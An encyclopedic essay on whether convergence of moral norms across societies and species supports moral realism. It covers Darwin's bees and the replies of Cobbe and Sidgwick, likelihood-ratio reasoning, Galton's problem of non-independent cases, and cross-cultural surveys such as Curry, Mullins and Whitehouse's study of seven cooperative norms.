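# Evolutionary convergence of moralities as evidence for moral realism

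## The argument and the ideas it uses

Moral convergence occurs when separate societies, or separate kinds of social animal, arrive at similar moral norms. Some philosophers treat it as evidence for moral realism, roughly the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If peoples who never met all condemn unprovoked killing and expect favours to be repaid, perhaps they have recognised the same moral truths. Other philosophers reply that natural selection would produce this agreement among cooperative creatures whether or not such truths exist. The dispute, an early version of which concerned bees, goes back to the first attempts to explain conscience by evolution.

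### Darwin's bees

Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* (1871, revised 1874) that any animal with strong social instincts would "inevitably acquire a moral sense or conscience" once its intellect came near the human level. He reasoned that social instincts are always present, whereas a desire such as hunger passes quickly and leaves only a faint memory. An animal able to recall its past would therefore find it painful to remember following the brief impulse at the expense of the lasting one. Language would then let the group tell its members what it expected of them, and habit would strengthen their response.

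Darwin predicted that intelligent social animals would converge on having a conscience but would differ in what they felt obliged to do. If people grew up under exactly the conditions of hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would interfere. Worker bees kill drones and queens kill young queens, and Darwin thought these instincts had spread because they served the hive.

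The Irish philosopher Frances Power Cobbe replied in "Darwinism in Morals" (1871), reprinted in Stone's *Frances Power Cobbe* (2022). She accepted that duties vary with circumstances, so that there would be no duty to feed the hungry in a world where nobody needed food. But she held that the principles behind the duties are fixed, like the axioms of geometry. We know from geometry that a triangle has half the area of a rectangle with the same base and height, but we have to measure a particular field to find out whether it is such a triangle. Similarly, she thought, we know the principle of benevolence by intuition and learn from experience how to carry it out. The bees troubled her because she thought benevolence could not be stretched to cover the workers' killing of the drones. She took Darwin to be saying that the principles themselves could have been reversed, in which case conscience,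 which she believed "points normally to one true Pole", would have nothing fixed to point to.

Cobbe also argued empirically that peoples who killed infants or the old because it was useful had never come to regard the killing as a duty. Her evidence for this was poor. Stone remarks that in a later essay, from 1874, Cobbe accepted the Victorian elite's assumptions about "primitive" peoples without question. In the same essay, Cobbe collected reports of families who killed aged parents with ceremony, or as an honourable release from suffering. Those reports are hard to reconcile with her claim that usefulness never turns into obligation, though they fit rather well with her other claim that one principle can have very different applications.

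Henry Sidgwick, the Cambridge utilitarian, reviewed Cobbe's book in 1872 and thought she had misread Darwin. He took Darwin to mean only that different acts would promote the general happiness in different conditions. He also doubted that clever bees would go on killing. A "superior bee", he wrote, "would aspire to a milder solution of the population question" (quoted in Lillehammer's *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man*). Darwin answered both critics in his second edition. He told Cobbe she had forgotten that the bees' instincts serve the good of their community, and he told Sidgwick that human beings had often solved their own population question by killing infant girls. Lillehammer observes that the two answers are in tension. If service to the community makes the bees' code acceptable, Darwin must either show that infanticide did not serve the communities that practised it or approve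 of it.

In 1876 Sidgwick gave a more general defence. He argued that every human faculty has a long history of development, including the one we use for higher mathematics, so anyone who distrusts conscience because it developed would have to distrust every other faculty too. Lillehammer thinks this misses the point of the bee example, which is that our moral beliefs could easily have had quite different content. That seems much less true of elementary arithmetic. A follower of Cobbe or Sidgwick can still say that people raised like bees would have failed to grasp the moral axioms, as they might have failed to grasp geometry. This reply defends moral truth against the bee example, but anyone who gives it cannot also argue from convergence, because finding agreement can raise our confidence in moral truth only if finding disagreement would lower it.

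### Realism and antirealism

Moral realism holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them, and that we can know some of these truths. Sterelny and Fraser (2017), in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, illustrate this with realism about subatomic particles, which holds that the particles exist independently of our opinions and that we can find out about them.

Philosophers, following Russ Shafer-Landau, call truths of this kind stance-independent. Attitudes can still matter as causes. Whether a joke harms someone may well depend on how she takes it, but if it does harm her, it does so even if everyone thinks it was harmless. Horn, in *Evolution and the Epistemological Challenge to Moral Realism*, adds the stricter condition that moral truths be independent of the attitudes people would have after ideal reflection. This rules out the view that an act is right just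 because fully informed and patient people would endorse it.

Realists disagree about what moral facts are. Robust realists hold that they are not natural facts and have no causal effects. On this view, the wrongness of cruelty is something like the fact that there are infinitely many primes, which no instrument detects and which would be true even if nobody had ever thought about it. Cobbe's view was a precursor. She held that the moral law lies outside nature and that we know its basic principles a priori, that is, without relying on experience. For her, conscience was a "Divine transcript" of the law, so God explained why the two match. A secular robust realist needs another explanation.

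According to naturalist realism, moral facts are natural facts. Sterelny and Fraser argue that they are facts about cooperation. On their view, moral truths are maxims that belong to near-optimal sets of norms, which would bring large and suitably shared gains to a group that adopted them. For example, a village might divide its irrigation water by a rule that everyone considers fair. Whether the rule sustains cooperation is a question of fact, and the whole village could be wrong about it. Sterelny and Fraser apply this account to only one strand of moral thinking, because they believe that moral norms also serve other functions, such as marking group membership, that do not involve tracking facts about cooperation.

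Antirealism is the view that there are no moral truths independent of our attitudes. It goes further than the sceptical view that such truths exist but we cannot know them. In *Better than Our Nature?*, Vlerick offers a moderate example by comparing wrongness to colour. Apples look red to us because of how human eyes respond to certain wavelengths. An animal with different eyes might see them differently, but a person who calls them red is not mistaken. Vlerick thinks killing a child for fun is wrong in much the same way, because human nature leads us to project that judgement onto the world. He calls his position "internal realism" but allows that "non-relativistic anti-realism" would do equally well, and it is antirealism by the definitions given here.

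Vlerick also distinguishes mind-independence from universality. Kant's ethics is supposed to bind every rational being, but on Vlerick's reading its truths depend on reasoning and so are not independent of minds. The distinction matters for convergence because agreement is primarily evidence of universality. Vlerick's theory would predict, for example, that every human society on record agrees that killing children for fun is wrong. A realist who wants to use convergence against this kind of antirealism therefore needs agreement beyond what a common human nature would produce.

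### Convergence, common descent and copying

In biology, two lineages converge when they evolve similar traits separately. Octopuses and vertebrates both have camera eyes, in which a lens focuses an image on a retina, although their last common ancestor probably had only simple light-sensitive organs. The separate origins are visible in the retina, where nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells in vertebrates and behind them in octopuses. Humans and chimpanzees also have similar eyes, but they inherited them from a common ancestor, so a biologist would count only one origin.

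The wings of birds and bats resemble each other through both common descent and convergence. Both lineages inherited their forelimb bones from an ancestor that could not fly, and each separately evolved a wing from them, birds with feathers and bats with skin stretched between the fingers. A resemblance between two moral codes may likewise be inherited at one level and independent at another, so anyone who claims convergence has to say which level they mean.

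Norms can also spread by copying. An octopus cannot borrow an eye, but a city can borrow its neighbour's laws.

The golden rule, that one should treat others as one would wish to be treated, shows how hard it can be to tell these processes apart. Vlerick notes that versions of it appear in ancient Greece, China and India, and in Judaism, Christianity, Islam and Buddhism. Some of these versions are not independent, since Christianity and Islam both drew on earlier Jewish tradition. Vlerick also explains the rule as an expression of innate human empathy. If he is right, the capacity behind the rule evolved once, in the common ancestors of all these peoples. Its many versions would then resemble the eyes of humans and chimpanzees, which were inherited from a common ancestor, more than those of humans and octopuses, which evolved separately.

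Similar caution applies to evidence from other primates. Vlerick cites a 2003 experiment in which Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal found that capuchin monkeys refused to cooperate when they received a smaller reward than their companions for the same effort. He takes it as a hint that some intuitions about fairness are older than the human species. If so, the similarity would again be due to common descent.

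Eyes and wings are both adapted to something real, light in one case and air in the other, but an eye gives its owner information about the world, while a wing only has to make flight possible. Realists who argue from convergence usually want moral beliefs to be like eyes, giving us information about moral truth. Their critics think norms are more like wings, similar solutions to a recurrent problem that don't involve perceiving moral truth. A naturalist realist might accept the comparison with wings, because there are facts about what flies, and on this view moral facts are facts about what keeps cooperation going.

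### Four kinds of agreement

People use "moral convergence" for at least four things. One is convergence between species, which is evolutionary in the ordinary sense that genes vary and fitness means reproductive success. The evidence for it is mostly behavioural. Darwin collected stories of a baboon that went back for a stranded youngster and a blind pelican that its companions had apparently fed, but also of herds that gored their wounded. Such reports may show similar conduct in different lineages, but they do not establish that any of these animals has beliefs about right and wrong.

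Convergence between human societies can be evolutionary in a wider sense. Norms may spread because the groups that hold them prosper, or because outsiders imitate successful people, and a norm's fitness is then its success in being copied. Two societies might also settle on similar norms because their members inherited the same evolved psychology, even if each society worked out its norms alone.

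Societies may also become more alike over time, for example by abolishing slavery or by extending moral concern to foreigners and animals. Whether this convergence is evolutionary depends on what causes it. Vlerick argues that empathy evolved because it helped groups outcompete their rivals, which it could do only if it was limited to members of the group. He thinks people later extended it because they reasoned that there is no principled difference between insiders and outsiders. If he is right, selection explains why people have empathy but not why they extended it to outsiders. If instead the more inclusive societies spread because they were richer or stronger, the process would count as cultural evolution.

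Finally, there is convergence among ideally reflective reasoners, the kind Sidgwick expected of his superior bee. It concerns what people would conclude if they had full information and made no errors of reasoning, so it is not evolutionary, and no such people exist to observe. Even perfect agreement among them would not settle the dispute over realism, because an antirealist can say that moral truth consists in what they would agree on.

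### The argument in steps

In its evolutionary form the realist argument runs as follows.

1. Many human societies, and perhaps some other social species, have similar moral norms.
2. They arrived at these norms independently, without inheriting them from a common source or copying them.
3. The best explanation of this independent agreement is that moral beliefs track moral truths.
4. So there are probably moral truths, and widely shared moral beliefs are probably close to some of them.

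The argument is an inference to the best explanation. When several surveyors measure a mountain separately and get nearly the same figure, we conclude that the figure is about right. Their agreement is evidence of the mountain's height but does not determine it. The realist reasons the same way about norms on which separately evolved moralities converge.

The usual reply to premise 1 is that moralities look similar only when they are described vaguely. Perhaps every society restricts killing, but societies have differed enormously over whom one may kill and why. Cobbe's distinction between fixed principles and varying applications does not solve this problem, because the more variation one attributes to application, the less content the principle has. Lillehammer points out that Sidgwick himself warned against "sham axioms", which seem self-evident only because they have almost no content.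 Agreement that good should be pursued and evil avoided would be weak evidence for moral realism.

Critics of premise 2 object that societies that share a trait may have inherited it from a common ancestor or copied it from one another, in which case they do not count as separate cases. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem.

Evolutionary critics mostly attack premise 3. They offer what the philosopher Sharon Street calls the adaptive link account, according to which certain moral judgements spread because they prompted behaviour that raised fitness, whether or not the judgements were true. Horn contrasts this with perception. The belief that a predator is nearby helps an animal only if a predator is nearby, whereas the belief that one ought to care for one's children would help a parent leave descendants just as much if our real obligation were to kill them. Some critics conclude that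 selection undermines moral beliefs altogether, but the reply to premise 3 requires only that the agreement has a good explanation that does not involve moral truth.

Robust realists have difficulty with the premise because they hold that moral facts have no causal effects, and so cannot have caused anyone's beliefs. They must explain the match between moral beliefs and moral facts in some other way, perhaps through a third factor, such as survival or cooperation, that accounts both for what we believe and for its being true. Naturalist realists have less difficulty, since the moral facts they have in mind do affect which groups and individuals flourish.

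A critic can also accept all three premises but resist a realist reading of the conclusion. People with normal sight agree, independently and correctly, that ripe tomatoes are red, but if Vlerick is right about colour, that redness depends on human eyes. Shared moral beliefs could likewise be accurate, but only about truths that depend on us. Moral realism therefore doesn't follow from step 4 without a separate reason to think that these truths are stance-independent.

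## When agreement counts as evidence of truth

The surveyors' agreement is good evidence of the mountain's height because they would be unlikely to agree if their instruments responded to something else. In general, evidence favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly, by dividing the probability of the evidence on one hypothesis by its probability on the other. A ratio above 1 means the evidence favours the first hypothesis, below 1 the second, and exactly 1 neither. We multiply our earlier odds on the first hypothesis by this ratio to get the odds we should give it now.

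### Ten societies and one norm

Suppose that ten societies with no contact between them all hold that favours must be repaid. Suppose also that each society had a 0.9 chance of holding this norm if moral beliefs track moral truth, and a 0.5 chance if moral beliefs are arbitrary. One society holding the norm is weak evidence for tracking, because this is only 1.8 times as likely if beliefs track truth as if they are arbitrary. But if the societies are independent, their probabilities multiply. The chance that all ten hold the norm is then about 0.35 if beliefs track truth and about 0.001 if they are arbitrary, a ratio of 1.8 to the tenth power, or about 357. Someone who started with odds of 99 to 1 against tracking should now have odds of about 3.6 to 1 in favour.

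If nine of the societies had copied the tenth, the ratio would still be only 1.8. The figure of 357 is also right only if we chose the norm before looking at which norms the societies share. Ten societies that each decided by coin toss would all accept a given norm about once in 1,024 tries, so a researcher who looked through a thousand possible norms would expect to find roughly one that all ten shared by luck.

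The larger problem is that few evolutionary critics think moral beliefs are arbitrary. On the adaptive link account, societies whose members repaid favours did better whether or not there is a real duty to repay them. If that pressure gives each society a 0.9 chance of holding the norm, the same chance as if beliefs track truth, the likelihood ratio is 1 however many societies agree. The table gives the ratio for other values, with the truth-tracking probability fixed at 0.9.

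| Chance of the norm on the rival hypothesis | Ratio from one society | Ratio from ten societies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 357 |
| 0.8 | 1.125 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.58 |

Nobody knows the real probabilities, but agreement loses most of its weight as evidence well before the rival hypothesis makes the norm as probable as tracking does. In the last row, fitness makes the norm slightly more probable than truth does, so agreement counts against realism.

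Even with a ratio of 1, the agreement can help realists against some opponents. Suppose someone gives equal probability to three hypotheses: that moral beliefs track truth, that they are adaptive whether true or not, and that they are arbitrary. After learning about the ten societies, she should nearly rule out the third, and her confidence in each of the other two should rise from a third to about a half. Agreement therefore supports realism over the view that morality is mere custom, but not over the view that it is an adaptation.

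Only norms about which these two hypotheses make different predictions can help us decide between them. Suppose we owe distant strangers as much help as we owe our neighbours, but selection makes a norm requiring this rare, so that a society has a 0.9 chance of holding it if beliefs track truth and only a 0.2 chance if they follow fitness. Finding a society with this norm would then favour truth-tracking by 4.5 to 1, while finding one without it would favour fitness by 8 to 1. A handful of such cases would be better evidence than any number of societies that repay favours, because both hypotheses predict that norm.

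The tracking hypothesis makes no predictions until we say which norms are true, and we can only say so by relying on the moral beliefs whose reliability is in question. For anyone who shares Cobbe's convictions, the tracking hypothesis and its rival predict different norms for Darwin's intelligent bees, but no such bees exist, so we can't check which prediction is right. The test is also of limited use against naturalist realists such as Sterelny and Fraser, who think that moral facts are largely facts about cooperation and so expect many true norms to increase fitness too.

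### Agreement reached through argument

People can also come to agree by arguing with one another. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued for realism from this kind of agreement. Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (2019) sets out and criticises his argument. To the objection that moral disagreements look impossible to resolve, Smith replied that past disagreements, such as those over slavery and women's rights, had looked just as entrenched until moral argument helped to remove them. He inferred by induction that fully rational people would come to agree on today's disputes as well. He thought the best explanation of this tendency was that we are converging on "a set of extremely unobvious *a priori* moral truths".

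Smith's convergence comes about through argument, so the people who converge are not independent, as the ten societies are. Their agreement is good evidence only if sound arguments persuaded them. Smith also ties moral truth to what fully rational creatures would desire, so his view may not count as realism on Horn's stricter definition. Hassan treats it as realism, but his criticism applies either way.

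Hassan grants for the sake of argument that moral views have converged, but he points out that people may have changed their minds for what he calls arational reasons, meaning reasons that do not come from rational debate about what is true. Even in a debate, a speaker's eloquence or good looks may sway the audience. People may also be afraid to stand out. Hassan cites a 1936 experiment in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif projected a spot of light in a dark room so that it appeared to move. Individuals at first saw very different movements, but their judgements converged when they had to describe them to a group. Since the movement was an illusion, their judgements converged without tracking the truth.

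Other causes of agreement do not involve argument. A community may need some shared rule more than it needs any particular one, as a football team needs its players to wear the same colour. Rulers can also reward or punish belief. Hassan's examples include the tax that early Islamic states levied on non-Muslims and the conversion of the Danes in the tenth century, when Christianity was useful to them against the Germans. He suggests that in each case people had practical reasons to adopt the dominant outlook, and that in the Islamic case later generations would have come to hold it sincerely.

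If such causes can produce moral agreement, why trust agreement in science? Hassan answers, following J. L. Mackie, that scientists who disagree about a hypothesis usually agree about what sort of experiment would settle the matter, whereas people who disagree about morality have no accepted method for doing so. He adds that fear of dissent does not plausibly explain agreement in fields that aim to make new discoveries. This second point seems generous to scientists, who also follow fashions, but the point about method is a good one.

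Realists have replied that separate accidents of persuasion and conquest could not explain such a broad trend. David Brink observed that people who changed their minds about practices such as slavery after informed reflection nearly always moved from approval to disapproval. Hassan accepts that the trend needs a general explanation, and he thinks a genealogy, a history of how our values arose and what purposes they served, could provide one. His main example is Nietzsche's story that oppressed people came to value equality and compassion out of resentment, because these values protected the weak and restrained the strong. Similar hierarchies elsewhere would have caused similar resentment, and the values would have spread to new areas of life as people found new uses for them.

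Hassan thinks the mere possibility of explanations like Nietzsche's is enough to defeat Smith's argument, though he does not claim that Nietzsche was right. This goes too far. An inference to the best explanation can still be sound when worse explanations are available, and a rival explanation reduces the likelihood ratio only to the extent that it makes the evidence probable. Nietzsche's explanation would also have to be reasonably plausible in its own right to take much support away from realism.

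Hassan's more modest conclusion, that realists who rely on convergence must first investigate its history, is sound. They need evidence that moral argument caused the change and that people accepted the arguments for good reasons. For slavery, it would help to know whether those who turned against it had encountered the arguments, and whether the arguments also persuaded people who stood to lose money from abolition. If opinion changed only where slavery had become unprofitable or an empire had suppressed it, Smith's explanation would look much less plausible.

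### Agreement between ethical theories

Hassan criticizes only the moral views of ordinary people, not those of moral philosophers. Moral philosophers disagree about what makes acts right, yet their theories often recommend the same acts. A consequentialist might tell a doctor not to lie to a patient because lies have bad results, and a Kantian might say the same because lying fails to respect the patient as a rational person. We naturally feel surer of the advice when both give it.

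Kappel, Andersen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Epistemic Significance of Convergence in Ethical Theory*, ask what could justify this extra assurance. They consider welfarist consequentialism, Kantianism, contractualism, common-sense morality and virtue ethics, which appear to give the same practical advice in many situations. They distinguish several kinds and structures of convergence and propose a way to think about its significance. But they argue that, even on the non-sceptical assumptions common in moral epistemology, it is harder than most people would think to explain why the agreement matters.

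Agreement among the theories, like agreement among the ten societies, would multiply the evidence if each theory were a separate and fairly reliable guide to right action. But the theories contradict one another about what makes acts right, so at most one of them is wholly correct. Agreement from a false theory counts as evidence only if we have some reason to trust its advice anyway. Usually the reason is that its advice fits our considered moral judgements, so we are relying on those judgements again.

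The theories also have not developed separately. *Looking Back and Ahead*, a chapter on why rival theories agree, considers the hypothesis that decades of dispute have brought them into line, as philosophers revised each theory in response to objections from the others. Consequentialists, for example, have repeatedly changed their account of which outcomes are good. If their critics' intuitions guided these changes, the resulting agreement gives little support to those intuitions, because the theories would have come to agree even if the intuitions were wrong.

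Agreement can still help a person who does not know which theory is correct. Suppose she gives consequentialism a probability of 0.4, Kantianism 0.3 and contractualism 0.2, leaving 0.1 for the chance that all three are false. If all three theories forbid a particular lie, she should be at least 90 per cent confident that it is wrong. If only consequentialism forbids it, that minimum falls to 40 per cent. She gains from the agreement even if the theories are not independent. But the calculation assumes that one of these theories is probably true, so a realist cannot use it to persuade an antirealist. *Moral underdetermination and a new skeptical challenge* goes further and advises antirealists to deny that agreement between rival theories gives us any more right to believe their shared verdicts.

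It would be more impressive if people who began with different moral views reached the same one by careful reflection. Philosophers often describe such reflection as a search for reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her general principles and her judgements about cases until they fit together. *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* reports computer simulations in which this process increased agreement somewhat but did not always lead to a single result. In the model in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, every individual was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but it was surprisingly difficult for a whole community to settle on a small number of them. So if people did all reach one moral view from very different starting points, the search for coherence would not be enough to explain it. This might help the realist, though an antirealist could still suspect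 that the starting points were more alike than they seemed.

### The argument from disagreement

Antirealists have more often argued from moral disagreement. In *Ethics* (1977), Mackie began his "argument from relativity" with the differences in moral codes between societies, between periods, and between groups within a society. He admitted that disagreement alone proves nothing, since scientists disagree too. But he thought that scientists disagree because their evidence is inadequate, whereas moral codes differ because people have different ways of life. On this view, people's moral beliefs reflect how they live rather than how well they perceive an objective moral order.

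Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, shows why the argument from disagreement must take this explanatory form. The fact that many ancient Greeks thought slavery permissible and we think it wrong does not show that there is no truth about slavery, because the Greeks may have been mistaken. The better argument is that moral disagreement is deep and wide, and that the best explanation of it is that moral opinions reflect cultures or ways of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) questions whether Mackie himself meant his argument as an inference to the best explanation, although many philosophers read it that way. On that reading, his argument mirrors the argument from convergence.

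Realists can explain much moral disagreement without giving up realism. People who disagree about the death penalty may disagree only about its effects. Self-interest can make someone reject a moral view that condemns what he wants to do. Derek Parfit suggested that secular moral reasoning is too young to have produced much agreement. Realists and antirealists tend to agree that the most troubling disagreements are those that would persist in the best conditions for inquiry, with no one misinformed or biased. The encyclopedia calls these "radical" disagreements.

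It is hard to tell whether any actual disagreement is radical. One candidate comes from the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who studied why some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. They traced the difference to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to minor insults. Many settlers in the South were descended from herders, for whom a reputation for violent retaliation helped deter cattle thieves. John Doris and colleagues argue that this disagreement might well survive ideal conditions, since neither side seems ignorant of any relevant fact. They admit their case is tentative, and critics reply that more systematic reflection might resolve the dispute. The case is still a good example of Mackie's kind of explanation, because it accounts for which people hold the norm by how their ancestors made a living, and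 would lead us to expect similar norms among unrelated herders.

McGrath (2010), in *Moral Realism without Convergence*, rejects the assumption, shared by prominent realists and many antirealists, that rational and informed people would agree about morality if realism were true. She argues that we have no reason to believe this and that realists are committed only to trivial claims about convergence. One such claim might be that people who believed all the moral truths and no moral falsehoods would agree. A fact can exist even if no one can discover it. For example, there was presumably a definite number of fish in the sea on the day Darwin was born, but no amount of reasoning will bring us to agree on what it was.

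McGrath's defence makes disagreement less of a threat to realism, but it also makes it harder to use agreement as support. If realism gives us no reason to expect people to agree, their agreement is no evidence for it. A realist who wants to use agreement as evidence must add that human beings are fairly good at discovering moral truths. Realism as defined earlier includes only the weaker claim that we can know some moral truths, and we could know some while being wrong about many others.

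Realists who don't rely on convergence also have to explain how people who disagree deeply can be talking about the same thing. If two societies apply their words for "right" to very different acts, the words may refer to different properties, and then the societies are not contradicting each other. *Normative realism* raises this problem for the realist Richard Boyd, whose theory of reference has been a model for philosophers who want to explain shared reference without expecting judgements ever to converge.

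### Whether agreement and disagreement must both count

Hassan quotes Michael Huemer, a realist, who says antirealists "can't have it both ways". Huemer argues that if disagreement would be evidence against realism, agreement must be evidence for it. Hassan denies this, because so many arational causes could have produced the agreement. Probability theory supports Huemer's claim that agreement would count in realism's favor if disagreement would count against it. Our confidence in realism before we look must equal the average of what it would be after each possible finding, weighted by that finding's probability. If finding disagreement would lower that confidence, finding agreement has to raise it at least a little.

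But agreement and disagreement need not be equally strong evidence, and this is compatible with most of Hassan's position. Suppose that agreement has a probability of 0.99 if realism is true and 0.9 if it is false, because conquest, conformity and shared needs would usually produce it anyway. Agreement then favours realism by a ratio of only 1.1, while disagreement would count against it by 10 to 1. An antirealist could consistently treat disagreement as a serious objection to realism and agreement as almost no support for it. Even that slight support may disappear once we learn how a particular agreement came about. If a conqueror imposed it, for example, it is hardly any evidence about moral truth.

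Agreement can also be stronger evidence for realism than disagreement is against it. Enoch concludes that disagreement has almost no weight against realism, and a realist who accepts this could still hope that agreement would strongly support it. If agreement has a probability of 0.1 if realism is true and 0.01 if it is false, then finding agreement would favour realism by 10 to 1, while failing to find it would count against realism by only about 1.1 to 1. But this requires the realist to hold that agreement would be very unlikely unless there were moral truths for people to discover. That is much easier to believe about agreement on duties to distant strangers than about agreement on repaying favours, which selection would probably produce anyway.

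## Whether the agreeing traditions are independent

The ten societies in the earlier example gave a likelihood ratio of 357 because each had settled on its norm independently. Hardly any real society has done so. Societies descend from older ones and trade with, convert and conquer their neighbours, so a norm that seems to have many origins may have only a few.

### Galton's objection to Tylor

Anthropologists met this problem as soon as they began to count customs across societies. In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), Edward Tylor tabulated the marriage customs of about 350 peoples and looked for "adhesions", customs that occur together more often than they would by chance. Among about 66 of these peoples, husbands or wives had to avoid their in-laws. More than thirty named parents after their children, as when the Bechuana of southern Africa called the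 missionary Robert Moffat "father of Mary". This naming custom occurred 22 times where husbands lived with their wives' families, though Tylor expected 11 by chance, and 14 times where husbands avoided their wives' relatives, though he expected 4. He wanted to infer from such patterns that the customs depended on "causes acting over the whole range of mankind".

In *Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'* (1889), the statistician Francis Galton objected that peoples may share a custom because they borrowed it or inherited it from common ancestors. If one people had adopted two customs together and later split into ten tribes, Tylor would have counted ten coincidences instead of one. He calculated his expected figures as if every people were a separate case, so he could not tell how surprising the observed figures were without knowing the peoples' histories.

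Tylor was studying links between customs, whereas the argument from convergence depends on how many times people arrived at the same norm. But both require counting separate cases, so Galton's objection applies to both.

### Inheritance, borrowing and a shared psychology

Common ancestry can link societies that are now far apart. The native languages of Madagascar and Hawaii, for example, descend from a single language spoken about five thousand years ago, and the people who spread those languages presumably brought their customs too.

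Peoples with unrelated languages can still borrow moral values from each other, and borrowing has helped to spread liberal values. A researcher who compared only peoples with unrelated languages could therefore still count borrowed values as independent agreement.

Even isolated peoples are not fully independent, because they share an evolved human psychology, which may include a readiness to resent cheats. Galton's objection concerned only inherited and borrowed customs, and most statistical corrections deal only with those.

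### How many cases the societies amount to

Suppose that we survey *n* societies for a norm and that ρ is the average correlation between pairs of them. If ρ is 0, knowing whether one society has the norm tells us nothing about the others, and if it is 1, they always match. The variance of the share of societies that hold the norm is then 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ times as large as it would be if they were independent. Dividing by this factor gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent societies that would be equally informative:

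effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Sixty societies with an average correlation of 0.1 therefore count as 60/6.9, or about 8.7, independent societies. At the same correlation, 256 societies count as only about 9.7, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here.

The evidence from the ten societies that repay favours weakens even more if their average correlation is 0.5, since they then count as about 1.8 independent societies. One society gave a likelihood ratio of 1.8, so the combined ratio is 1.8 to the power of 1.8, or roughly 3, instead of 357. Someone who began with odds of 99 to 1 against truth-tracking would still have odds of about 33 to 1 against it. This is only a rough illustration, because the formula concerns the variance of an average and does not strictly apply to likelihood ratios. But an exact calculation for one case gives a similar answer.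 If it is equally likely that all ten took the norm from one source or that each settled the matter alone, the correlation is 0.5. The probability that all ten hold the norm is then about 0.62 if beliefs track truth and 0.25 if they are arbitrary, which gives a ratio of 2.5.

### Correcting for dependence

The simplest remedy is to choose societies that are far apart. George Murdock and Douglas White drew up the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample for this purpose in 1969. They sorted some 1,200 peoples into about 200 groups of closely related cultures and chose representatives for a sample of 186 societies. They still found clusters of three to ten neighbouring societies that were similar in language, economy, political organisation or rules of descent. A crude rule of thumb that allows for this clustering reduces the 186 societies to the equivalent of between 58 and 107 independent ones.

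Spacing also throws away information, because closely related societies that differ can show how a custom changes. Biologists had developed ways to compare related species without counting the same evolutionary change twice. The anthropologist Ruth Mace recalls that she and Mark Pagel argued in 1994 that these phylogenetic methods were "appropriate, and indeed essential" for testing hypotheses about the evolution of culture. A researcher who uses them builds a family tree of the societies, usually from their languages. She marks which living societies have a custom and uses a model of how often societies gain and lose it to estimate which of their ancestors had it. She can then count how many times the custom arose, which may be far fewer than the number of societies that now have it.

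Among nine related cultures, five might keep an old pair of customs while four have a new pair. If the four inherited the new pair from a single ancestor, the two customs changed together only once, perhaps by coincidence. If each of the four changed both customs independently of the others, the customs are probably connected. A table of the nine cultures' customs would look the same in either case, so we need the cultures' family tree to distinguish the two.

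The tree has its own weakness because it treats societies as getting their customs mainly from their ancestors, when they can also borrow them from each other. Stephen Jay Gould remarked in 1987 that an artisan might need only five minutes with a wheel or a snowshoe to copy another culture's achievement. A simulation study whose abstract appears in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography found that even small amounts of borrowing disrupted one of the tree-based methods.

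Researchers can account for both ancestry and borrowing in one statistical model. They measure the geographic distance between each pair of nations and how closely related their languages are. Under the model, nations that are close in either way should resemble each other, so researchers attribute to a supposed cause, such as wealth, only the differences beyond those expected from proximity and ancestry.

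Such controls have considerably changed published findings. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, reviewed the 100 most cited cross-national studies of economic development and values and found that few controlled for dependence between nations. In their simulations, most of the usual controls were too weak to prevent false positives. When they reanalysed twelve published correlations with stricter controls, half were compatible with no relationship.

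Correcting for the links between societies can also uncover a relationship. An early test on 60 societies found no support for the hypothesis that gambling is more common in societies with commercial money and social inequality and rarer among nomadic herders. When researchers allowed for the links, they found that inequality was related to gambling. These were all studies of correlations, so they don't show how many shared moral norms have independent origins. But they do show that we can't assume dependence is small enough to ignore.

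### Seven norms in sixty societies

The best-known survey of shared moral norms is *Is It Good to Cooperate?* by Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019). They think morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to derive seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, and predicted that people everywhere would consider all seven morally good. This answers one of the worries about the ten societies, because the researchers derived the norms from a theory rather than searching for whatever the societies happened to share.

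Their material came from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies. They used a random sample of 60 societies, stratified by region, each with at least 1,200 pages of documentation. In each society, a trained ethnographer who knew the language had stayed for more than a year. Searches by subject and keyword produced 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two of the authors judged whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then judged the 1,426 paragraphs they had found relevant.

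The coders agreed only moderately at first, with a kappa of 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. For dividing disputed resources, kappa was 0.14, mainly because the third coder had counted ordinary sharing as well. The coders discussed their differences until they agreed on everything, and ended with 962 moral judgements, 961 of them favourable.

| Behaviour | Societies with a favourable judgement (of 60) | Favourable paragraphs | Unfavourable paragraphs |
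|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 | 218 | 1 |
| Helping kin | 47 | 214 | 0 |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 127 | 0 |
| Reciprocating | 43 | 151 | 0 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | 133 | 0 |
| Being brave | 32 | 101 | 0 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 | 17 | 0 |

The one unfavourable paragraph reported that people in Chuuk, in Micronesia, admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of others. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk supported respect for property. Most of the gaps are probably due to incomplete records, since the researchers found more of the norms in societies with more paragraphs in the archive (a correlation of 0.43). They also found no significant difference between regions in how often the norms appeared.

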